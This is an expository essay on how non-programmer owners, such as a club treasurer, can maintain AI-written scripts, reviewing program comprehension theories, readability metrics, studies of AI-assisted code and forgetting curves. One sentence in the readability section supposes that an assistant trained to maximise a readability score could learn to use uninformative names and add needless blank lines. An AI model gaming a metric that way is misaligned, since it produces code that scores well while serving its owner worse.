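# Writing code that its owner can maintain without remembering how it works

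## How people understand and maintain code

Software maintenance means changing a program after people have begun to use it, whether to fix a fault, adapt it to new surroundings or add something. It takes up a large part of the effort that goes into software. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, cited an estimate that professional programmers spend more than half their time on it, mostly on programs that somebody else wrote. Before changing a program, a person has to work out what it does and why, which researchers call program comprehension. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in professional programmers and programming students, but AI assistants now write programs for people who are neither.

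Suppose a sports club's volunteer treasurer, who cannot program, asks an AI assistant for a script (a short program that does one job) to read a payments file downloaded from the bank, compare it with the membership list and email every member whose fee is late. The script works, and the treasurer runs it on the first of each month. Ten months later the bank renames a column in its file from "Reference" to "Payment reference", and the script stops with an error message. By then the treasurer has forgotten most of the conversation that produced the script.

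For those ten months the script was correct in the ordinary sense, because the right members got the right emails. The international standard on software quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines functional correctness as a product's capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users". Maintainability is a separate quality. Following the standard's 2011 edition, ISO 25010, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product or system to improve it, correct it or adapt it to a new environment or new requirements. The 2011 edition divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. The treasurer's trouble starts with analysability, which *Maintainability*, an online summary of that edition, explains as how well someone can diagnose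 a fault or foresee the effects of a change.

The 2011 definition doesn't specify who modifies the product. arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently "the intended maintainers" can modify it. By that definition, the script is close to unmaintainable if its intended maintainer is the treasurer, even though a professional could probably find the fault in minutes and would have no complaint about the code.

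Call the person who will have to run, judge, change or repair a program later its owner, whoever or whatever wrote it. An owner may need to do four things:

- Operate the program. The treasurer has to save the bank's file under the right name, start the script and know that real emails will go out when it runs.
- Judge its output. A member who gets a reminder replies that they paid in March. Did the script miss the payment, did the member mistype their membership number, or did the money never arrive?
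- Change it, because the club now wants something different. The committee might decide, for example, that members can pay in two halves.
- Repair it when it stops working or starts to work wrongly, as after the bank's renaming.

Only changing and repairing count as maintenance, but both depend on judging the script's output. Luckily, the renamed column made the script stop, so the fault was easy to notice. If the bank had instead started listing amounts in cents, the script would have run without an error and counted a payment of 75 cents as a full fee of 60 euros. An owner who couldn't judge the output would not know that the script needed repair.

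How much of the code an owner has looked at depends on the kind of assistant they used. Borg and colleagues sort assistants into three generations. Code completion tools, such as GitHub Copilot in its 2021 release, suggest the next few lines while a programmer types, so they are of little use to someone who is not already writing code. Chat assistants, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, answer a request in text, and the person puts the code in place. A treasurer who uses one has at least copied the script into a file and seen its length. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, accept a task, then plan, edit files, run programs, check the results and revise until they reach a stopping point. The person prompts and reviews, and may never open the file. This is one way to build up what researchers call comprehension debt, the gap between what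 an owner understands of the code and what they need to understand to maintain it.

The treasurer can paste the error message into an assistant and ask for a fix. That may well be enough for a renamed column, though somebody still has to judge whether the fix is right. Should coding assistants aim for the owner's understanding as well as correct code? If so, how could anyone measure that understanding, or train an assistant to produce it, when the owner is a novice?

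### Eight lines of the script

Theories of program comprehension are easier to follow with some code in view. The part of the script that does the work is eight lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
1  paid = set()
2  for row in csv.DictReader(open("bank.csv")):
3      if float(row["Amount"]) >= 60:
4          paid.add(row["Reference"])
5  if today > due_date:
6      for member in members:
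7          if member["number"] not in paid:
8              send_email(member["email"], reminder)
```

Line 1 makes an empty collection named `paid`. Lines 2 to 4 go through the bank's file row by row and add the reference of every payment of at least 60, the yearly fee, to `paid`. Members type their membership number as the reference, so `paid` then holds the number of everyone who has paid. Line 5 checks that the deadline has passed. Lines 6 to 8 email anyone on the membership list whose number is missing from `paid`. After the bank's change, line 4 looks up a column that no longer exists, so Python stops with a message that ends in `KeyError: 'Reference'`.

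### Reading from the top down

Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that people understand programs by guessing and checking. As Tiemens (1989) describes it in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, the reader forms a primary hypothesis about the whole program as soon as they have any information, and the program's name is often enough. From a file called `late_fees.py`, a programmer might guess that it chases unpaid fees. That guess leads to narrower ones, such as that the program must get the payments from somewhere, decide who has paid, and contact the rest. The reader keeps narrowing until a hypothesis is specific enough to check, then scans the code for what Brooks called beacons, visible details that signal a particular operation. A classic beacon for sorting is a pair of loops with a swap of two values inside. In the treasurer's script, `send_email` is a beacon for contacting people,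 and the loop over `bank.csv` is one for reading payments.

After confirming a hypothesis, the reader links it to the lines that implement it and returns to one that is still unconfirmed. They fully understand the program when they have linked every hypothesis to code and explained every line. The reader's purpose determines which branches they follow. A programmer investigating the script's `KeyError` would look at the code that reads payments and could ignore the emails at first.

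On this account the treasurer starts rather well. They know the club's fees better than any programmer does, so their primary hypothesis is right, and they could probably supply the next layer too. They get stuck at the beacons. Susan Wiedenbeck had people study a program briefly and then recall it. Tiemens reports that experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others. The experts' advantage on beacon lines was significant. The novices' apparent preference for the other lines means little, because the difference was not statistically significant and novices tended to remember the start of the program, while many of the beacons were deep inside it. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) later found that novices hardly discriminate between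 areas of a program, while more experienced programmers concentrate on the areas that matter.

In Brooks's theory, readers whose hypothesis fails a check tend to reread the code and try to make it fit that hypothesis, because they can rarely think of many alternatives. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a survey of six theories, add that experts drop doubtful hypotheses much more quickly than novices do. A treasurer who wrongly decides that the error must come from the email system could spend an evening on the wrong half of the script.

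### Building up from the lines

The opposite route starts with the text. *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman and Mayer, 1979) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that programmers keep in long-term memory. Syntactic knowledge is the detail of a particular language, such as where the colon goes in line 2. People learn it by rote and forget it easily. Semantic knowledge consists of general ideas that hold across languages, from what it means to store a value to strategies for searching a list. A reader uses both to turn the text into an internal picture of what the program does. Because short-term memory holds only about seven items, the reader does this by chunking, which means grouping several lines into one item with a meaning, then grouping those items in turn. Lines 1 to 4 become "find out who has paid", and lines 5 to 8 become "after the deadline, write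 to the rest". Those two become "remind late payers", and the reader can then forget the individual lines.

Shneiderman and Mayer's main evidence is a memory test. Seventy-nine people, from nonprogrammers to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two FORTRAN listings of about 20 statements each, one a working program and the other a program with its lines shuffled. Nonprogrammers did about equally badly on both, while professionals did badly on the shuffled listing but excelled on the working program. When advanced subjects made mistakes, they would write back a program that did the same thing with different variable names or with some statements in another order, because they had remembered the program's meaning and rebuilt the text from it.

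This account predicts that the treasurer will struggle to understand the script. Without semantic knowledge of programming, the treasurer can't group the eight lines into larger chunks, and eight lines with several unfamiliar marks in each are more than short-term memory holds. The real script should therefore be hardly easier for the treasurer to take in than the same lines in random order. Shneiderman and Mayer also held that the internal picture resists forgetting once a reader has formed it, but the treasurer never formed one.

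An assistant might be able to do the chunking in advance by dividing the script into named parts. Shneiderman and Mayer report two small experiments on how dividing a program affects comprehension. In the first, 30 students who were learning an assembly language (a low-level language close to the machine's own instructions) took a comprehension test on one of three versions of a program. Students whose version had parts with clear functions averaged 89.5 out of 100, against 77.3 for a single unbroken sequence and 67.9 for a program cut up arbitrarily. The differences fell a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the second, 39 students in a class that had not practised subroutines (named parts that a program can call on) took the same kind of test. The well-divided version had the lowest average, 47.8, against 57.8 for the arbitrarily cut one and 60.8 for the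 unbroken one, but these differences were not significant either. Together, these weak results suggest that a good division helps readers who already know how to use divisions.

Pennington asked what a reader's mental picture of a program looks like when it first forms. A program's text contains several kinds of information. For example, the script contains goals (reminders for people who owe money), the order in which things happen, the conditions that trigger each action, and the path of each piece of data, such as a membership number that goes from the bank's file into `paid` and then into the comparison on line 7. No way of writing the program makes all of these equally easy to see.

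She tested 80 professional programmers by having them study short programs, then showing them single lines and asking whether each had been in the program. People should recognise a line faster straight after another line that they have stored in the same mental unit, so the response times show which lines they had grouped together. The results suggested that they grouped lines by procedure, meaning steps that run in sequence or repeat together, rather than by purpose. Forty professionals who studied and then modified a longer program also began with procedure, although their task seemed to influence which relations dominated later. Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe the two stages as a program model, which follows the order of execution, and a situation model, which restates the code in terms of the real world. For example, line 4 adds a value to a set in the program model and records that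 this member has paid in the situation model.

The treasurer's position is the reverse of the professional's, because they start with most of the situation model but cannot build the program model underneath it. They therefore learn little from an explanation of what the script is for. They need to know how "this member has paid" connects to line 4.

### Familiar patterns and conventions

*Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) proposed that experts recognise chunks of code using two kinds of knowledge. They know plans, which are generic fragments that achieve common purposes, and rules of discourse, which are the conventions by which programmers expect one another to put plans together. A very simple plan is a counter, which starts at zero and goes up by one each time something happens. Lines 1 to 4 of the script follow a similar plan, starting with an empty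 collection, going through a list and adding whatever passes a test. A programmer who has seen this plan a few hundred times reads line 1 and half expects line 4. The rules of discourse include the conventions that a variable's name reflects its job and that a program does not test for a condition that could never be true.

Pennington summarises the experiments behind the theory. When Soloway and his colleagues removed a line from a program, programmers filled the gap with the line the plan called for. They had more trouble with programs whose plan structure the researchers had disrupted. When a program contained conflicting cues about which plan it followed, experts could resolve the conflict but novices could not. Von Mayrhauser and Vans conclude that unconventional code is much harder to understand, even for experts. Surveys disagree about whether the theory is bottom-up or top-down. Tiemens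 calls it primarily bottom-up because the reader recognises plans in the code and combines them into goals. Von Mayrhauser and Vans class it as top-down because plans create expectations that the reader then checks.

On this view, a novice is someone who lacks the stock of plans that comes from experience. An assistant that follows every convention therefore writes code that experts find easy, but most of those conventions don't help the treasurer. The convention about names is an exception. Because `paid`, `member` and `send_email` are ordinary English, they help a little even if the reader knows no plans at all. If the assistant had called the collection `s`, a programmer would still have worked out its purpose from the pattern, but the treasurer would have lost one of the few clues they can use.

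A reader can also misunderstand a plan when its parts lie far apart. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warned that a maintainer's understanding can go wrong when it rests on purely local clues. In the script, for example, line 4 fills the collection and line 7 consults it. The treasurer, or an assistant that has only the error message to go on, might look at line 4 alone and replace `row["Reference"]` with `row.get("Reference")`. This is a common way in Python to fetch a value that may be missing, and it returns an empty value where the original would halt the program. The error disappears, but `paid` now contains only that empty value, so no member's number matches it and line 8 sends a reminder to the entire club. The right repair is to write the bank's new column name on line 4, and reading line 7 is enough to see why the choice matters.

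### Switching between the routes

Von Mayrhauser and Vans concluded that no single theory accounts for everything programmers do with unfamiliar code. Their integrated metamodel combines the top-down theory of Soloway and his colleagues with Pennington's bottom-up theory. In the metamodel, a reader may be working from expectations, building a program model or building a situation model, and can switch between these activities at any moment. Whatever the reader has built during one is available during the others.

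A programmer given the treasurer's error message might start at line 4, where the message points, and read it literally. They recognise the collecting pattern and guess that this part finds out who has paid, so they look for where the program uses the answer and find line 7. If they have never met `csv.DictReader`, they go back to line 2, read it word by word, and work out that it labels each value with the heading of its column. That explains the error, so they open the bank's file, find the new heading and change one word in the script. Each step relies on something the programmer already knows. The treasurer knows only the purpose of the script and a few English words, so they can't take most of these steps.

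Von Mayrhauser and Vans acknowledge gaps in the evidence for the combined theory. Most of the experiments in their survey used programs of under 900 lines, and only one used a program of more than 40,000, though this hardly matters for a script of eight lines. A more important gap is that most of the theories assume the reader wants to understand the whole program, whereas someone with a narrow job may do better with partial understanding. The treasurer's repair requires knowing only that the word in quotation marks on line 4 must match a column heading in the bank's file, and that whatever line 4 collects determines who gets an email on line 7.

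## Why readability depends on the reader

If the theories of comprehension are right, the difficulty of the treasurer's script depends on who is reading it. A programmer can understand its eight lines in a minute or so, while the treasurer may get stuck on the second line. Tools that score readability ignore this difference. They measure the text of a program and return one score for all readers. If one score worked for everyone, an assistant could write for a high score without knowing anything about the owner.

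### How a readability score is built

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) defined readability as a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand, and tried to predict that judgment from surface features of the code. They asked 120 computer science students to rate the same 100 snippets from open-source Java programs on a scale from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The snippets averaged 7.7 lines. The students saw no surrounding code, and the researchers deliberately didn't define "readable" for them.

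Buse and Weimer averaged the 120 ratings of each snippet. The averages fell into two clusters, so they labeled snippets below 3.14 "less readable" and the others "more readable". They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into groups, on simple measures such as line length and the number of names per line. The best classifiers sorted 75% to 80% of the snippets correctly.

These results give some support to the idea that readability belongs to the code. Students tended to agree somewhat about which snippets were readable. The average student scored 0.55 against the group's average ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In large open-source projects, functions that the tool judged less readable were also more likely to have needed a bug fix.

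Averaging readers' ratings also leaves out most personal preference and captures the factors readers share, as Buse and Weimer acknowledge. Agreement with the group's own average varied with training. It was about 0.6 for third- and fourth-year students and under 0.5 for first-year students, although graduate students broke the trend. The average is therefore least informative about beginners.

Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, went back to the same ratings and predicted them better with only three measures:

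```
z = 8.87 - 0.033 V + 0.40 Lines - 1.5 Entropy
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a snippet belongs to the "more readable" group. Its three ingredients are:

- Lines, the number of lines in the snippet, including comments and blank lines.
- V, the volume, a measure that Maurice Halstead introduced in 1977. Count all the operators (symbols, keywords, the names of functions) and operands (the things they act on, such as variables and numbers) and call the total N. Call the number of different ones n. Then V = N × log₂ n, roughly the number of bits needed to write the snippet down if every item took the same space.
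- Entropy, which measures how evenly the snippet uses its characters. If p is the share of the text that a given character makes up, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the characters. A text that repeats a few characters has low entropy, and one that spreads its use over many has high entropy.

More material lowers the score, and spreading the same material over more lines raises it. Volume and lines alone explained about half of the variation in the average ratings, and entropy added a little. Posnett and colleagues also tried replacing volume with entropy computed over whole words and symbols, but that worked less well. They warned against applying the formula blindly. The snippets were only 4 to 11 lines long, and the students who rated them had no stake in the code and did not have to work with it afterwards.

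### One function written two ways

The part of the treasurer's script that works out who owes money can be written as a function, a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. An experienced Python programmer might write this:

```
def late_members(members, payments):
    paid = {p["Reference"] for p in payments
            if float(p["Amount"]) >= 60}
    return [m for m in members if m["number"] not in paid]
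```

Someone who wanted every step in view might write this:

```
def late_members(members, payments):
    paid = set()
    for payment in payments:
        amount = float(payment["Amount"])
        if amount >= 60:
            paid.add(payment["Reference"])
    late = []
    for member in members:
        if member["number"] not in paid:
            late.append(member)
    return late
```

Both correctly return the same list. For the formula, each word, number, quoted string and symbol counts as one item, and a pair of brackets counts as one symbol. The compact version has 39 items, 24 of them distinct, so V is 39 × log₂ 24, or 178.8. Its entropy, counting spaces and line breaks as characters, is 4.33. That makes z = 8.87 − 5.90 + 1.60 − 6.50 = −1.93, and the score is 0.13.

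| | Compact version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 4 | 11 |
| Items (N) | 39 | 58 |
| Different items (n) | 24 | 29 |
| Volume (V) | 178.8 | 281.8 |
| Entropy | 4.33 | 4.11 |
| z | −1.93 | −2.19 |
| Score | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The formula puts both versions deep in the "less readable" group and gives them nearly the same score. Posnett and colleagues fitted it to Java, so the low scores may mean little in Python, and the comparison between the versions is more interesting. But that comparison depends on what is counted. If the count leaves out commas, colons and full stops, the compact version gets 0.19 and the plain one 0.34, which reverses their order.

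Renaming `paid` to `s` in the plain version raises its score from 0.100 to 0.105, although the code becomes harder for the treasurer to read. The volume doesn't change, because the number of different items stays the same, but entropy falls slightly. Adding six blank lines raises the score from 0.10 to 0.55, enough to move the function into the "more readable" group, though at 17 lines it is then longer than any snippet used to build the formula. An assistant trained to maximise this score could learn to use uninformative names and add unnecessary blank lines.

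The treasurer would struggle mostly with the order of the compact version. Line 2 begins with what to collect, `p["Reference"]`, then says where it comes from, and the condition comes only on line 3. The reader also has to know that the curly brackets build a collection and that `p` stands for one payment at a time. The plain version follows the order a person would use on paper: take a payment, look at the amount and, if it is at least 60, note who paid. When the bank renames its column, the plain version's error message also points to a line that does only one thing.

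An expert may well prefer the compact version, because they recognise the pattern as a single chunk and read it about as fast as a sentence. They also know that a Python comprehension is meant to build a collection, whereas a loop can do anything, so they would have to check every line of the loop to be sure that nothing else happens in it.

The plain version may be right for the treasurer, but this is only a prediction. Its eleven lines are more to take in, and `float` and `append` are still jargon.

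### Raters who disagree with each other and with themselves

Readability scores might be more useful if they were fitted to the individual reader. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Buse and Weimer's ratings and on a second set in which nine computer science students rated 200 longer Java snippets. The paper grouped the ratings into unreadable (1 or 2), neutral (3) and readable (4 or 5), then measured how well a model could predict the label a particular person gave.

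Vitale and colleagues open with a four-line snippet that some students rated 1 out of 5 and others 5 out of 5. They suspect that some students rewarded it for being short, while others marked it down for its lack of indentation and names like `jj_scanpos`. Posnett and colleagues had earlier been unable to explain why the same snippet had a low average rating even though its volume was also low. When students disagree this strongly, the average may not describe any of their opinions.

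Vitale and colleagues found that general models, which give every reader the same answer, were 64% accurate on one set of ratings and 47% on the other. They also calculated that a perfect general model, one that always gave a snippet its most common label, would on average identify only 42% of the longer snippets that a given person had called unreadable, and 49% of Buse and Weimer's. No score based on the code alone could reliably do much better on these ratings.

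To personalize predictions of readability, Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three of a person's ratings as examples and asked it to predict the others. They tried three ways of choosing the examples. None consistently beat the best general model, a much smaller one built on measurements of the code, and most results were worse. On Buse and Weimer's snippets, with the most controversial snippets as examples, GPT-4o found 19% of the snippets that the person had called unreadable, while the general model found 54%.

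To find out why, they drew 384 random pairs of snippets from each set, along with one person's ratings of both snippets in each pair, and looked for any reason in the code that could explain the two ratings. They accepted even reasons they disagreed with, such as a preference for less descriptive names, but still found none in 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's set and 23% of the pairs from the other. In one case, a student had rated one of two very similar snippets neutral and the other readable.

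If people contradict themselves this often, some of the disagreement between them must be noise, so the snippet with ratings of 1 and 5 doesn't prove that two kinds of reader exist. But the failure of the personalized model doesn't show that readers are alike. Three examples are very few, and a model can't learn a stable preference from someone whose ratings are unstable. GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller model when it had no personal examples, which suggests that it predicted these ratings poorly to begin with. The study does show that asking people to rate short snippets is a poor way to find out what a particular person can read. Vitale and colleagues suggest more principled measures, such as the time a person needs to read the code.

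All of these raters could program, at least a little. Two students who disagree about indentation probably differ much less from each other than either does from the treasurer.

### What novices prefer and what they understand

Studies of students can at least separate what novices like from what they understand. In *Linking Code Readability, Structure, and Comprehension among Novices*, Wiese, Rafferty and Fox (2019) surveyed 231 undergraduates with one or two semesters of Java, 75 from a data structures course and 156 from the software engineering course that follows it. One comparison was between a compound condition, such as "if the amount is at least 60 and the reference is a member's number", and two nested conditions, where the program tests the amount and then, inside that test, the reference. Experts prefer the compound form, but the difference had no significant effect on these students'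 comprehension.

This result counts against both the simple rule that shorter steps help beginners and the rule that the expert's form is better for everyone. Both forms may also have been easy enough for students with a semester or more of practice. The treasurer hasn't had that practice, and the result may not apply to someone who doesn't know what a condition is.

What students have been taught could also affect which code they find readable. In *Replicating Novices' Struggles with Coding Style*, Wiese, Rafferty and colleagues (2019) studied the question again with students elsewhere, including some at a liberal arts college where lessons on style stressed variable names and comments over code structure. A student who has learned to look for good names might call code readable for reasons that another student never considers.

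In *Readable vs. Writable code*, Wiese, Rafferty and Pyper describe a later survey of 328 second- and third-semester students, designed to find out why students' choices of code structure often differ from experts'. Students may not know what experts prefer, may find other structures easier to read, or may know better but forget when they write. The students wrote short functions and also picked the version that was most readable or had the best style.

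Asking an owner whether the code looks readable isn't enough. If the treasurer says the plain version seems clear, that is useful, since an owner who finds code forbidding may never open it. But we still don't know whether the treasurer could find the word to change when the script stops working.

### How code from assistants compares

Programmers usually find code written by AI assistants readable. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) interviewed 15 developers to identify 12 aspects of code that affect its readability, then had 390 programmers rate 120 AI-written snippets on them. Programmers and readability models often both gave concise, working code high scores, but the correlation between their scores was limited overall.

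Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared newer models with people on a larger scale. They collected 2,735 Python tasks with human solutions written before 2022, and had GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and two Chinese models solve the same tasks. The models' code scored about the same as the human code on an automatic readability measure. But it had its own pattern of faults that the overall score didn't show, including needlessly complex structures, comments that repeated what the code already showed, and calls to unfamiliar outside functions.

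These faults would trouble some readers more than others. A professional skims past a redundant comment, but the treasurer might be glad of one like "add this payment's reference to the set of paid references", although adding that the word in quotation marks must match the bank's column heading would make it more helpful. The professional can quickly look up an unfamiliar function, but the treasurer may not know what to search for.

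Asking for more readable code helps somewhat. Ye and colleagues varied the wording of the request and found that it played a limited role overall. The style description, the constraints and the function's signature (its name and inputs) were most strongly associated with readability. They again measured readability with their automatic score, so the result is weak evidence of how readable any particular person would find the code.

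If a request for readable code doesn't say who will read it, a model has to assume a reader. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 Java snippets and then keep improving its own result, for five rounds in total. In the first rounds the model renamed things, split the code into more functions and removed comments. After that it changed less and less until the code was stable. This happened even when the researchers had first replaced the names with meaningless ones or deleted the comments. They conclude that the model seems to have an internal idea of what optimally readable code looks like.

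Judging by those changes, that idea resembles a tidy professional's. Splitting code into more functions suits people used to following calls between functions, and removing comments suits people who don't need them. Peitek and colleagues recommend protecting comments that human readers find valuable. The experiment had no human readers, so it can't show whether the stable version was easier for anyone to read. By asking to "make this more readable", the treasurer could easily lose the one comment that explained the bank's column.

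### A test with professionals who had never seen the code

Ratings and scores are indirect measures of whether an owner can change the code. Extension tasks, in which people add to or change existing code, test this more directly. The best experiment of this kind on AI-assisted code is Borg and colleagues' from late 2024, which had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

The experiment had two phases. In the first, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes and submitted 76 working solutions, 39 from people who used AI assistants and 37 from people who didn't. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it, without AI, to let users search by cost. If assistants produced code that was harder for others to maintain, the participants who received it should have taken longer or left the code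 in a worse state.

Participants who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes and the others took 173, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The average scores for code quality were nearly the same, at 8.49 against 8.44 out of 10, and so was how productive participants felt they had been. An additional analysis suggested that quality was higher when the code's original author habitually used AI, but only by about 0.1 points.

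In the first phase, 79% of AI-assisted solutions added comments, compared with 54% of the others. In the second phase, 55% of the people who inherited AI-assisted code made an overly complex function worse, compared with 31% of the other group. These differences didn't measurably increase the time the work took.

Borg and colleagues found no significant difference, but they could have missed a real one. They planned for 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. About half of all participants worked in more than one sitting, so the researchers had to rely largely on those people's own estimates of their time. The times come only from people who submitted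 a working solution, a third of those assigned to the second phase, so the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing.

Still, this is decent evidence that AI-assisted code isn't much harder to work on for a professional who has never seen it before. Some participants were beginners in Java, but they usually had years of experience in other languages, and several said they spent most of their time learning the tools around the code. One of them would probably fix the treasurer's script quickly, even if they had never used Python.

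The experiment did not test novices or people returning to code they had made themselves, with or without an assistant. It also took place before coding agents were common. Most of the AI users in the first phase worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. So a programmer had guided the AI-assisted code and decided what to keep before anyone else extended it, whereas the treasurer's script went straight from the assistant into use.

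## What owners forget about their own code

The professionals in Borg and colleagues' experiment extended code they had never seen, whereas the treasurer took part in the conversation that produced the script and might remember some of it ten months later. Researchers have rarely measured how much that kind of memory helps. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) checked an earlier review of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well people understood their own code.

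An owner who opens a program every week can rely on memory. The treasurer opens the script only when something goes wrong, perhaps once a year, and by then the club may have elected a new treasurer who never saw the conversation. A programmer in that position could spend an hour or an afternoon rereading the code and recover most of what they had forgotten. The treasurer can't, because they never understood the eight lines of Python in the first place. An owner who returns rarely and can't read code should be able to maintain the program without remembering how it works.

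Whether code should be written for a reader who remembers nothing depends on how fast owners forget and what they forget first. Such code is longer and slower to read, and most owners remember something. If they remembered what they need to make repairs, writing code this way would be asking too much.

### A forgetting curve for code

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described forgetting as exponential decay:

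```
R = e^(-t/s)
```

R is the share of the material that a person still remembers, t is the number of days since they last studied it, and s is the memory strength, also in days. After s days, they remember 37% of the material. The larger s is, the more slowly they forget.

*Do You Remember This Source Code?* (Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this curve fits programmers' memory of their own code. The researchers surveyed developers from ten open-source projects and kept 60 responses. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they knew its content from 1 (barely the purpose) to 9 (purpose, usage and structure). The researchers treated a rating of 4 as 40% familiarity. They took the date of each developer's last edit and the number of days on which they had edited the file from the projects' records.

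The curve fitted the data from all 60 developers badly. Average familiarity fell at first, then rose again at around 100 days, because several people who had been away that long had edited their files many times before. Among the 27 who had edited on only one day, familiarity followed Ebbinghaus's curve much more closely. Krüger and colleagues calculated the memory strength s for each of these 27 and found a median of 65 days. At that strength, developers lose half of their familiarity after about 45 days.

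Suppose the treasurer had understood the script completely on the first day and never looked at the code again. With s = 65, the formula gives:

```
 1 month   (30 days):  e^(-30/65)  = 0.63
 3 months  (90 days):  e^(-90/65)  = 0.25
10 months (300 days):  e^(-300/65) = 0.01
```

Krüger and colleagues also calculated s in two other ways. They got 90 days from all 60 developers, including those who had edited repeatedly, and 43 days from the developers' own guesses at how long they take to forget half a file. With s at 90 days, the treasurer would remember 37% after three months and 4% after ten. With s at 43 days, those figures would be 12% and 0.1%. The three-month figure is quite uncertain, but the ten-month figure is close to zero in every case.

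I wouldn't take that last figure literally, though. The lowest rating a developer could give was 1, or 10%, which the 65-day curve reaches after about 150 days. The four developers who gave that rating had last edited their files an average of 206 days earlier, when the curve is at 4%. To check that people had the right file in mind, the survey also excluded those who badly misremembered its length or the date of their last edit, which may have removed some of the most forgetful.

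Developers reported greater familiarity with a file when they had edited it on more days (a correlation of 0.67) and when they had written a larger share of its current lines (0.55). One developer who had edited a file on 11 days still rated their familiarity 8 out of 9 after 299 days. The size of the file made no significant difference. Neither did how closely developers said they followed other people's changes to it, perhaps because some of them only read the notifications. *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (Cury, Avelino and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern across 113 projects. Of the measures from the projects' histories, having created the file had the strongest positive correlation with a developer's knowledge of it, and the time since their last change had the strongest negative one.

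The treasurer has neither advantage. They wrote none of the script, and running it every month only reminds them how to run it. If a coding agent later changes the script, skimming its report of the change may help them as little as the notifications helped the developers.

### Purpose lasts longer than detail

People forget some things about a program faster than others, but the formula treats familiarity with a file as a single quantity. Krüger and Hebig (2020), in *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about mostly small systems they had worked on. The developers answered from memory, then checked their answers against the code with the interviewer.

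The owners answered 80% of the questions correctly overall. They did best on general questions, such as what a file was for, what data it changed and which file controlled the rest. They got between 55% and 75% right on details of single methods (named pieces of code, much like functions), such as which inputs a method needs. The difference between general and detailed questions was statistically significant.

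Krüger and Hebig found no significant correlation between how long ago a developer had last edited a file and how well they answered questions about it, which is hard to reconcile with the forgetting curve. Many of the 17 were the only developer of their system, so repeated contact may have protected them from forgetting, as it did some developers in the earlier survey. Another difference is that the earlier survey asked developers how much they knew, whereas this study tested them. Krüger and Hebig compared the two measures and found no significant correlation, though with 17 people they could only have detected a strong one. I trust the test answers more than the self-ratings, so I'd treat the 65-day figure as a rough guide at best.

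Developers also remembered best what they considered important, and few thought the details of methods were worth remembering. That is reasonable for programmers, who can look up a detail in the code within seconds. It works badly for the treasurer, who remembers the script's purpose but knew that before the assistant wrote it. To repair the script after the bank's change, they need the column name on line 4.

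Few experiments follow the same people over time, partly because participants drop out. In *How Explicit Feature Traces Did Not Impact Developers' Memory*, Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues questioned developers about the same code at intervals of two weeks or more. Of the 49 who started, 19 answered the second round and only 8 answered every round. Most scores stayed between 60% and 80%, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion.

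Two other teams published their plans as registered reports, whose study designs are reviewed before any data is collected. Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development*, planned to have 40 students return to a project after eight days, with half of them doing two extra tasks in between. In a pilot with four people, the two who did the extra tasks finished the last one in 73 and 99 minutes, compared with 175 and 229 for the other two, but they had also been faster on the first task. Amoroso d'Aragona, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *Breaks and Code Quality*, planned to check whether developers write worse code after longer breaks from a project. Neither team appears to have published results.

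In *Field Experiment of the Memory Retention of Programmers Regarding Source Code*, Fekete and Porkoláb (2023) asked master's students to find and replace one line in a small C++ program, then gave them the same task about two months later. Sixteen students took part both times. Fourteen remembered the task clearly, and nine could describe steps of their solution. They remembered names much less well. Shown a list of 30 names, nine of which appeared in the program, they picked 43% of the real ones and 22% of the false ones. All 12 students with both times on record were faster the second time, taking about 10 minutes on average instead of 25.

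So people can benefit from earlier work on a program even when they have lost most of the details. But these students could program, had found the line themselves, and faced the same problem again, while the treasurer's next problem will probably be new. The experiment also had no group that saw the program for the first time in the second session, so some of the gain may come from two more months of studying C++.

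### Forgetting faster or learning less

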